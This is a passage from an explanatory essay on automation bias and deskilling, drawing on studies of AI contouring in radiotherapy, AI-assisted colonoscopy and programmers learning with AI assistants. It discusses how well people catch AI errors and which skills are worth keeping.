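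| Physicist | Wrong margins found | Correct margins flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |

The first three physicists flagged 31 of 48 correct margins as wrong between them. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, reviewers who flagged correct margins at that rate would raise about 64 false alarms for every real error.

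For half the patients, the researchers added "NonStandardMargin" to the target's name wherever the margin was wrong. The label made no difference, perhaps because nobody expects a target's name to contain information about its margin. Experience, which ranged from three months to ten years, did not matter either.

All five physicists worked at one hospital, and five of the 20 plans were faulty, a far higher rate than they would meet in practice. A margin should be easier to check than an outline, because it has a right answer. Two of the physicists measured the margin by hand on the screen, which is difficult for a curved surface in three dimensions. Another redrew it in a different planning system, which expands outlines slightly differently. A program that knew the prescribed margin and allowed for differences of about a millimeter could check margins better than either method.

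Court and colleagues are changing the software to offer each hospital's standard margins by default and to warn users who alter them. Both changes apply before the plan is made, which seems sensible because reviewing it afterward is so unreliable.

### Correcting an outline that AI has drawn

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured how much of a software error remains after a physician corrects it. They studied bladder cancer treatment in which staff take a new scan at each session. Software adjusts the target's outline to fit that day's anatomy, guided partly by organs that AI has outlined, and a physician corrects the result.

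The researchers found 13 places where two programs put the edge of the target more than 5 mm apart and a nearby landmark, such as bone, showed the true position. Thirteen physicians at a hospital in Essen, Germany, then corrected each case three times in separate sessions, each time starting from a different program's outline without knowing which. If physicians corrected outlines fully, their final versions would not depend on which outline they started from.

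The quality of the starting outline strongly affected the corrected one. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started worse was still worse after correction. On average, about 70 percent of the original error remained, so an edge 10 mm out of place would still be about 7 mm out. The best physician left 43 percent of the error, and at least one corrected none of it overall. Physicians with more than two years' outlining experience left 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error than newer colleagues.

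The researchers also merged all the physicians' corrected outlines into a consensus, which still contained 62 percent of the error. Pooling opinions normally cancels individual mistakes, but this was a common-cause error because the physicians had all started from the same wrong outline.

The places in the study were chosen for their difficulty, and they were small, typically 1.4 percent of the target's volume. With a 3 mm margin, five of the 13 missed regions would have received too little dose before correction and three after it. With a 7 mm margin, only one would have. Random errors would also partly average out, because staff redraw the target at every session. In ordinary treatment, staff use one set of outlines for the whole course, so an error would recur every day.

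Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, compared edited AI outlines with outlines drawn from scratch. Two Iranian oncologists, each with over ten years' experience, first worked by hand and then, two months later, corrected AI outlines of the same patients. A panel of three experts drew a reference. The researchers scored similarity with the Dice coefficient:

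Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (first volume + second volume)

A score of 1 means that two outlines are identical, and 0 means that they don't overlap at all.

| Prostate target | Drawn by hand | AI outline after editing |
|---|---|---|
| The two oncologists compared with each other | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist compared with the reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist compared with the reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |

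With AI, the oncologists agreed more with each other but less with the experts, so a department that tracked only agreement between its doctors would have recorded an improvement. Editing raised the AI outlines above their initial score of 0.74, but not to the level of the outlines the oncologists drew themselves.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias, but they also suggest that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted an outline as good enough because a small change would not affect the dose. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the oncologists why they left a line unchanged. The researchers made new plans from each set of outlines, and all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria. But the researchers appear to have judged each plan by the outlines it was made from, and the faulty plan in the 470 MU example would also pass that test.

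The results are better for organs. In the same study, edited AI outlines of the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones were about as close to the reference as hand-drawn ones, or closer. The largest trial, *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy* (Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 97 oncologists from 23 institutions in low- and middle-income countries and randomly assigned each institution to outline eight head and neck organs by hand or with AI. Three experts drew the reference outlines without seeing the AI versions. Before any teaching, the AI group was closer to the experts on five of the eight organs and saved more than six minutes on the jaw alone.

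These findings are compatible. AI help is most useful where the organ has a clear edge and the person contours less well than the software. It is riskiest for targets, where an experienced oncologist knows things the scan doesn't show.

### Can regular users tell which outlines are wrong?

An abstract from the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO, 2026) reports a test of how well users judge AI outlines. Experts sorted 127 AI outlines of 13 organs into four groups: correct, in need of minor changes, wrong in a consistent direction, or randomly wrong. Ten people who regularly used the program then judged ten outlines each. They chose the right group 57 percent of the time. They recognized 65 percent of the gross random errors but only half of the consistent ones.

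Consistent errors are more worrying than random failures, which harm one patient and often look odd. A program that always draws the salivary gland slightly too small repeats the error in every patient, and users come to see that shape as normal. Users caught 83 percent of the consistent spinal cord errors, which the hospitals had already taught them to look for, and 17 percent of the consistent parotid gland errors, which they had not been taught to look for. The organs may also differ in difficulty, and with 100 judgments in all, each figure rests on few cases. Still, telling staff about a program's known faults takes little effort, and the Royal College of Radiologists recommends it.

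The college's list of typical faults includes a spinal cord that ends too early, a stomach that overlaps the bowel, missing slices, and organs distorted by a tumor or a metal hip. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*, by Fan, Wang and colleagues, found outlines that were fragmented or spread far into neighboring organs, although the four programs followed outlining guidelines more consistently than people did.

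Gross errors in AI contours may now be too rare for people to find reliably. *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (2024) argues that inspectors who rarely encounter an error will sometimes miss it, and recommends focusing human checks where they are most needed instead of inspecting every organ outline. If one outline in 1,000 were grossly wrong, someone who reviewed ten organs in each of 200 patients a year would encounter about two such errors among 2,000 outlines.

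Software can search for unusual outlines without getting tired. *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours* describes one such check and its test on 227 planted errors, including wrong volumes, wrong positions and stray slices. This approach suits organs because, unlike tumors, they have a typical size and position.

### What does it mean when staff edit less?

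*A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent evaluation in routine care, covering 626 patients in eight English radiotherapy departments. Reviewers scored 396 sets of AI outlines and judged that 16 percent needed no edits, 64 percent minor edits, 16 percent moderate edits and 3.5 percent major edits. Breast outlines needed the least work, and prostate and head-and-neck outlines the most.

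Other counts are quite different. In *BAT-RM* (2026), oncologists testing a new program for cervical cancer left between 31 and 70 percent of cases unedited, depending on their experience, with experts editing least. In the survey by Vorbach and colleagues, 11 percent of users said they could accept at least 80 percent of organ outlines uncorrected, while 17 percent said that 80 percent needed correction. The answers did not differ significantly between brands of software, so much of the variation probably comes from the reviewers' standards or their patients.

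A low editing rate can mean that the software is good or that staff aren't checking its outlines closely. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations from 2025, suggests watching whether the same AI model's outlines match the final versions more and more closely while people spend less time adjusting them, which may be a sign of automation bias.

*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, reports on this kind of monitoring for more than 400 patients in Cyprus in 2023 and 2024. Staff edited 13 of 14 structures less in routine use than they had when the hospital first evaluated the program. For the brain, only one of four radiographers still corrected as much as before. In the ten days after staff saw these results, one radiographer's similarity score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means much more editing. The extra edits may not have been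 improvements, because people who have just heard that they edit too little may start changing lines that were fine.

Another ESTRO (2026) abstract shows how easily the warning sign could mislead. Six clinicians edited human-drawn outlines for rectal cancer in two rounds two months apart, believing that AI had drawn them. In the second round, their median time fell from 6.2 to 3.4 minutes, and they changed much less. They attributed their behavior to workload, memory, mood, anchoring and practice at the task.

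That experiment mainly tested uncertainty maps, which color the parts of an outline where the software's output is most uncertain. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review from November, proposes such displays as a partial remedy for automation bias. In the experiment, the maps did not affect how long clinicians spent editing or how much they changed, and the clinicians said they did not trust the maps much. The outlines were already good, so there was little for the maps to show. They may still help when the outlines are bad.

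### Who has to look, and for how long?

British rules make whoever approves the outline responsible for it. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, allowed hospitals to use nine AI outlining products while their makers gather evidence. The draft guidance required a trained professional to review every AI outline and edit it as needed, according to the Society of Radiographers' *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023). Guberina and colleagues note that systems that adapt the plan at each session have American and European clearance only to assist staff, and that both a physician and a medical physicist must approve each new plan.

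The Royal College of Radiologists gives the most detailed instructions. *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring*, a journal article by Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), summarizes them. Before using an auto-contouring program, a department should test it on at least 20 local patients for each type of treatment, including some with unusual anatomy. It should test the program again at least once a year and whenever its scanners change. For each patient, the reviewer should check every structure on every slice and in three planes, starting with the target and the organs next to it.

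If ten organs each appear on 40 slices, staff have 400 outlines to check. At two seconds each, a single pass in one plane takes over 13 minutes. In the survey by Vorbach and colleagues, 41 percent of users estimated that AI saved them 11 to 20 minutes per patient. A department that bought the software to save time has a reason to shorten the checking. The college asks hospitals to reserve time for this checking in staff schedules.

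The college also advises reviewers to concentrate on places where the dose changes steeply, because an error there does the most harm. People may not be good at this, though the principle is sound. In an experiment that Kamath describes, four radiation oncologists and three physicists judged 54 variations in the targets of patients with glioblastoma, a brain tumor. The oncologists struggled to predict by eye which variations would significantly change the dose. A program that quickly recalculates the dose for a changed outline could help reviewers decide where to look.

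AI has also changed who reviews the outlines. In the English evaluation, oncologists reviewed every hand-drawn set of organ outlines, and oncologists had also drawn most of them. With AI, the first reviewer was a dosimetrist in 43 percent of cases and an oncologist in 38 percent. A dosimetrist who looks for errors in an outline may be more critical than an oncologist who has just drawn it, so this change isn't necessarily a step backward. The oncologist still approves the final plan. Patients did not start treatment any sooner with AI, partly because departments held their review sessions at fixed times. The median wait from scan to first treatment was 17 days with AI and 15 without, which was not a significant difference.

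### What happens to trainees?

Young oncologists learn what anatomy looks like on a scan through the tedious work of drawing organs by hand, slice after slice. In a survey by Vorbach and colleagues, 46.6 percent of respondents thought that AI outlining would harm this part of residents' training. Physicists were more worried than physicians. Some of the American respondents to a survey by Sohn and colleagues feared that trainees would accept AI output uncritically.

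The evidence so far is indirect. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) tested a new program with 17 oncologists on chest scans. The seven junior oncologists consulted a colleague in 51.6 percent of cases without AI and 13.5 percent with it, a drop of about three-quarters. Their outlines also became more accurate, so many of the lost consultations may have been unnecessary. But fewer consultations also mean fewer second opinions for patients and fewer chances for junior doctors to learn from senior ones about difficult cases.

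The trial by Rasmussen and colleagues included a teaching session on outlining guidelines. Without AI, the session improved accuracy for two of the eight organs. The gains from teaching and AI together mostly lasted to the six-month follow-up, though accuracy for the thyroid declined. Participants used AI in the follow-up rounds, so the results don't show what they could have done without it. Testing people without AI after they had learned with it would settle the question, but none of these studies did that.

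Even without that evidence, the Royal College of Radiologists requires anyone who reviews AI outlines to be able to draw them by hand and to maintain the skill, if necessary by outlining some patients manually. It also tells departments to give trainees real cases to outline and to keep a fully manual procedure ready in case the software fails. *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that trainees will move from manual tasks toward oversight and suggests simulations with immediate feedback. Simulated cases could include planted errors so that trainees can practice finding mistakes they might otherwise see only a few times a year.

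### Could planning get safer while review gets weaker?

There is a case for using AI even if reviewers miss some of its errors. The programs outline an organ the same way however busy the staff are. Automatic transfer and checking remove the kind of copying error that harmed Lisa Norris in Glasgow. In a country with few oncologists, the alternative to a quick review of an AI plan may be a long wait or no treatment. The Royal College of Radiologists (2025) has warned about bias but still urged the British government to fund wider use of AI.

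Some of the reassuring evidence is weaker than it looks. The Cleveland Clinic's *Clinical Outcomes for AI vs. Physician-Drawn Contours After Prostate Brachytherapy Comparable* (2025) reports wide differences between AI and physician outlines but no notable difference in how patients fared. The outlines were drawn on scans taken after the implant, so they could not have changed where the radioactive sources were placed.

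Invented numbers show how the two effects might combine. Each row covers 1,000 patients.

| Situation | Serious outline errors | Share that reviewers catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw, colleagues review | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| AI draws, people review less carefully | 8 | 25% | 6 |
| The same, after an unnoticed fault in the AI | 40 | 25% | 30 |

In the second row, patients are safer than before even though the reviewers are half as effective. The third row shows that a department that relies on the software being right has less protection when the software's performance changes. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a realistic cause, a scanner upgrade that slightly alters the images without anyone considering the effect on the outlining program.

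Yearly tests on stored scans would miss such a change if the stored images came from before the upgrade. A department could instead have an oncologist outline one new patient in 20 by hand before opening the AI version, then compare the two. In a department with 1,000 patients a year, that is about one patient a week. This would keep the oncologists in practice, and a fault that affected everyone would probably show up within a month or two. It would almost never catch a failure that affects one patient in 1,000, so someone would still have to look at the AI outlines for the other 950.

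## How far do these cases predict what happens to other professions that rely on AI?

Programmers, lawyers and doctors in many specialties now hand AI some of the work that they will later have to check. The history of radiotherapy planning suggests an argument about what could happen to them:

1. A machine takes over a task.
2. People stop doing the task themselves.
3. They lose either the ability to check the machine or the occasion to do so.
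4. A systematic error then reaches many people before anyone notices.

Bainbridge described much of the third step in industrial plants in 1983, and *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* later warned radiotherapy departments that expertise fades when nobody uses it.

At North Staffordshire, Panama and Maryland, staff had the tables and arithmetic they needed, but nothing in their routine called for a separate calculation. There is little sign that they had lost the ability to do one, so the accidents support only the argument that reliance on computers can leave work unchecked, not that it erodes skill. Most recent research on AI measures skill. A study could therefore find that doctors keep all their skill without showing whether they use it to check the AI.

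### Do doctors get worse when the AI is off?

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark anything on the video that looks like a polyp. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a program in late 2021. The centers were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

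Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterward, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. At those rates, doctors would miss about 60 more affected patients per 1,000 examined. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, counting those done with and without it. The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance.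 A rate as high as 37.5 percent may have been partly luck and might have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centers that started with the highest rates.

A change in patients could explain two other figures in the study about as well as a loss of skill could. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, although AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points in randomized trials. Patients with any adenomas also had as many on average as before (1.92 compared with 1.91), although a less careful doctor should have missed some second and third adenomas too. Chance could also explain either figure. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the 25.3 percent differently, suggesting that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided group have already got worse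 from using it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. Two other studies have since looked for the effect and not found it. One of them, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

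| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their figure for the last phase is less reliable because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in it. The experienced doctors did about as well in all three phases, but they gained nothing from the AI. If they mostly ignored its marks, they had little chance to become dependent on them.

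A Japanese team led by Okumura tracked doctors at one center for three years and found no decline in how well they performed colonoscopies without AI, according to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than using AI.

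Pedersen and colleagues also suggest how the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish drop would then be a temporary lapse in attention that disappears once the AI is gone. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, which fits this explanation. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival camps.)

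If doctors' loss of skill is only temporary, those who stop using AI should regain it. That is less reassuring for anyone relying on doctors to check AI, because those doctors use it every week.

### Do people learn less with AI help?

The colonoscopy research concerns whether experts lose a skill they already have. Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill, as Bainbridge feared would happen to the second generation of plant operators.

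In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required it, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, compared with about 65 percent for the other group. (A summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin, gives 67 percent, but the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 fits 65.) The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

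The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check AI's work. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. But results varied widely among people with AI, depending on how they used it.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
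| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The trial measured what people learned about one tool in 35 minutes at most, with a quiz right afterward, so it cannot show whether programmers lose skills they have had for years.

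*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found a similar gap among 55 computing students. Those with ChatGPT earned 89 percent of the marks for their code, compared with 69 percent for those with ordinary web search. But the ChatGPT group scored lower on questions about the work, both immediately (41 compared with 53 percent) and 48 hours later (39 compared with 52 percent). Most of these questions were about the tasks the students had just done, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean the students were weaker programmers in general.

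Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. More of them broke the rules during that test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, they were 3.9 points ahead, although that difference could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 57th percentile.

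According to the newsletter The Commonplace (2026), Maier and colleagues pooled 23 studies and found that coding assistants raised output but had no significant effect on learning.

Differences in how people use AI could explain much of this conflict. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners toward different uses of the same tool, such as getting hints instead of answers. In four of them, learners steered toward doing more of the thinking themselves scored higher afterward. This is better evidence than the Trio table because the learners did not choose their own approach. In one of the four, a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted AI improved practice work in mathematics by 48 percent but lowered later exam results by 17 percent, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026).

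The effect of AI on skill may also depend on experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which using an AI drafting tool improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users linked to the teams for two elite international competitions. Users decided for themselves whether to use AI, so those who were already struggling may have turned to it more.

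This evidence doesn't establish that whole professions are losing skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that is hard to find out. Experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people without measuring what they learn. Radiotherapy has a similar gap, because nobody recorded how accurate hand calculations used to be.

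The third step is therefore plausible for beginners who let AI do the work, but unproven for experts. Radiotherapy planners had less choice about how to use their software than chatbot users have. A planning computer calculated the dose but could not explain the inverse-square correction to a trainee, whereas a chatbot can also teach the task it can do.

### Would anyone notice a repeated error?

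The colonoscopy studies and the Trio trial measured how people work without AI. They did not test the fourth step, whether people notice when AI is wrong. The closest evidence comes from AI programs used in radiotherapy, where physicians who corrected faulty outlines left most of the error in place, and regular users recognized only about half of the consistent errors.

The older accidents also show that the fourth step can happen without any loss of skill. Even a perfectly trained profession could pass on a systematic error if nobody has the time or a reason to check. This part of the precedent applies most directly to AI, because organizations often adopt AI to save the time that checking would take.

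Colonoscopy also resembles the North Staffordshire underdoses in that some errors can be hard to detect. If AI marks a harmless fold of bowel as a polyp, the doctor can look again, and a laboratory can examine any tissue removed. If both the AI and the doctor miss an adenoma, the patient goes home with a normal result. Cancer may appear years later, but it sometimes appears after careful examinations too, so one case would not reveal a fault in the software.

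### How AI differs from planning software

An error in a planning system produced the same wrong number each time the system was given the same input. The error therefore affected every patient with the same kind of plan, but a single well-chosen test could expose it.

An AI program's errors can be much more scattered than a planning system's. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer in 2 percent of cases, with no pattern that its users can see. One test case has a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem, and 100 cases have an 87 percent chance. The program would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting 150 cases in a row right. Testing before use can estimate how often such a program fails, but it can't show whether the next answer is right, so people have to keep checking while they use it. Scattered errors would harm about 20 people in 1,000, though, while a fault in a planning system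 could harm everyone who had the affected treatment.

The contrast has exceptions. The Panama software followed fixed rules, but its errors seemed to come and go because they depended on the direction in which someone traced a block. An AI program can also make the same mistake in every case, such as always drawing the salivary gland too small. If thousands of organizations use the same AI model, a consistent error could affect far more people than any single hospital treats. Each organization would see only its own few cases and might attribute them to bad luck.

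AI's work is also often harder to check against a right answer. In radiotherapy, a short formula gives a dose to within a few percent, so a planner can spot a setting that is twice as high as it should be without understanding the software. Some other professions have similar checks. The students in Bergh and Vassar's experiment wrote code that an automatic test could run and mark. But someone has to write such tests from the original requirements. If the same AI writes both the program and its tests, both can contain the same misreading of a requirement, and the faulty program will pass.

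There is no formula for checking an essay or a legal argument. Contractor and Reyes had three or four people grade each student essay on a scale from 0 to 10, then averaged their scores with an AI program's. A law firm could not afford that for every document, and an average grade would not reveal one false statement in an otherwise good text. A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists and supports the argument, which is closer to a hand calculation. Finding out whether the AI left out a better argument takes longer, because the lawyer has to repeat some of the original research.

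AI can do some of this checking itself, and cheaply enough to cover work that nobody checked before. As with second dose programs, the check is less useful the more errors the two systems share. A second system is more likely to be independent if it comes from a different developer and works from the original documents instead of the first system's summary. Even then, both may have learned the same mistake from similar training material.

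A human check does not guarantee independence either. The two Edinburgh radiographers worked separately and left out the same step.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing some skills does little harm. Hardly anyone in radiotherapy now needs to add up isodose charts by hand. Shen and Tamkin likewise expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less to programmers than finding errors and understanding how a program works.

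van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the Polish study's title, apply this reasoning to doctors. They call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They compare this with calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when AI is absent or misleading.

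Contractor and Reyes found something like this. Their students spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information, and they learned more. In the Polish study, the doctors' detection rate with AI was no higher than their earlier rate without it, so those figures don't support the same conclusion. In a reply to the letter, three of the Polish study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating. They also cited pilots whose manual flying had suffered from heavy automation, which makes autopilot a less reassuring comparison than van de Sande and colleagues suggest.

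Keeping a manual check takes time, and it can also add errors. Suppose AI gets five of 1,000 cases wrong. A human checker catches three of the five but also mistakenly changes 1 percent of the correct answers, which is about ten cases. If the checker's version always stands, about 12 cases end up wrong instead of five. The check helps only if a disagreement leads someone to investigate. If all of the roughly 13 disputed cases were then decided correctly, two errors would remain. Edinburgh had such a disagreement, but staff changed the software's input until its result matched their hand calculation.

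As AI becomes more accurate, a larger share of its disagreements with humans will be due to human mistakes. That is a good reason to stop accepting the human's answer by default, but the two answers are still worth comparing because a fault in the AI could suddenly make its errors more common.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Practicing without AI could harm some patients, though. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the share of patients with a detected polyp by almost 8 percentage points among inexperienced doctors, so if they did 100 colonoscopies without it for practice, they might miss polyps in about eight more patients. Among experienced doctors, AI made no measurable difference, so practicing without it would apparently not harm their patients. Beginners need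 the practice most, so it makes sense for them to do more of it on recorded colonoscopies with the AI's marks removed, where missing a polyp doesn't harm a patient.
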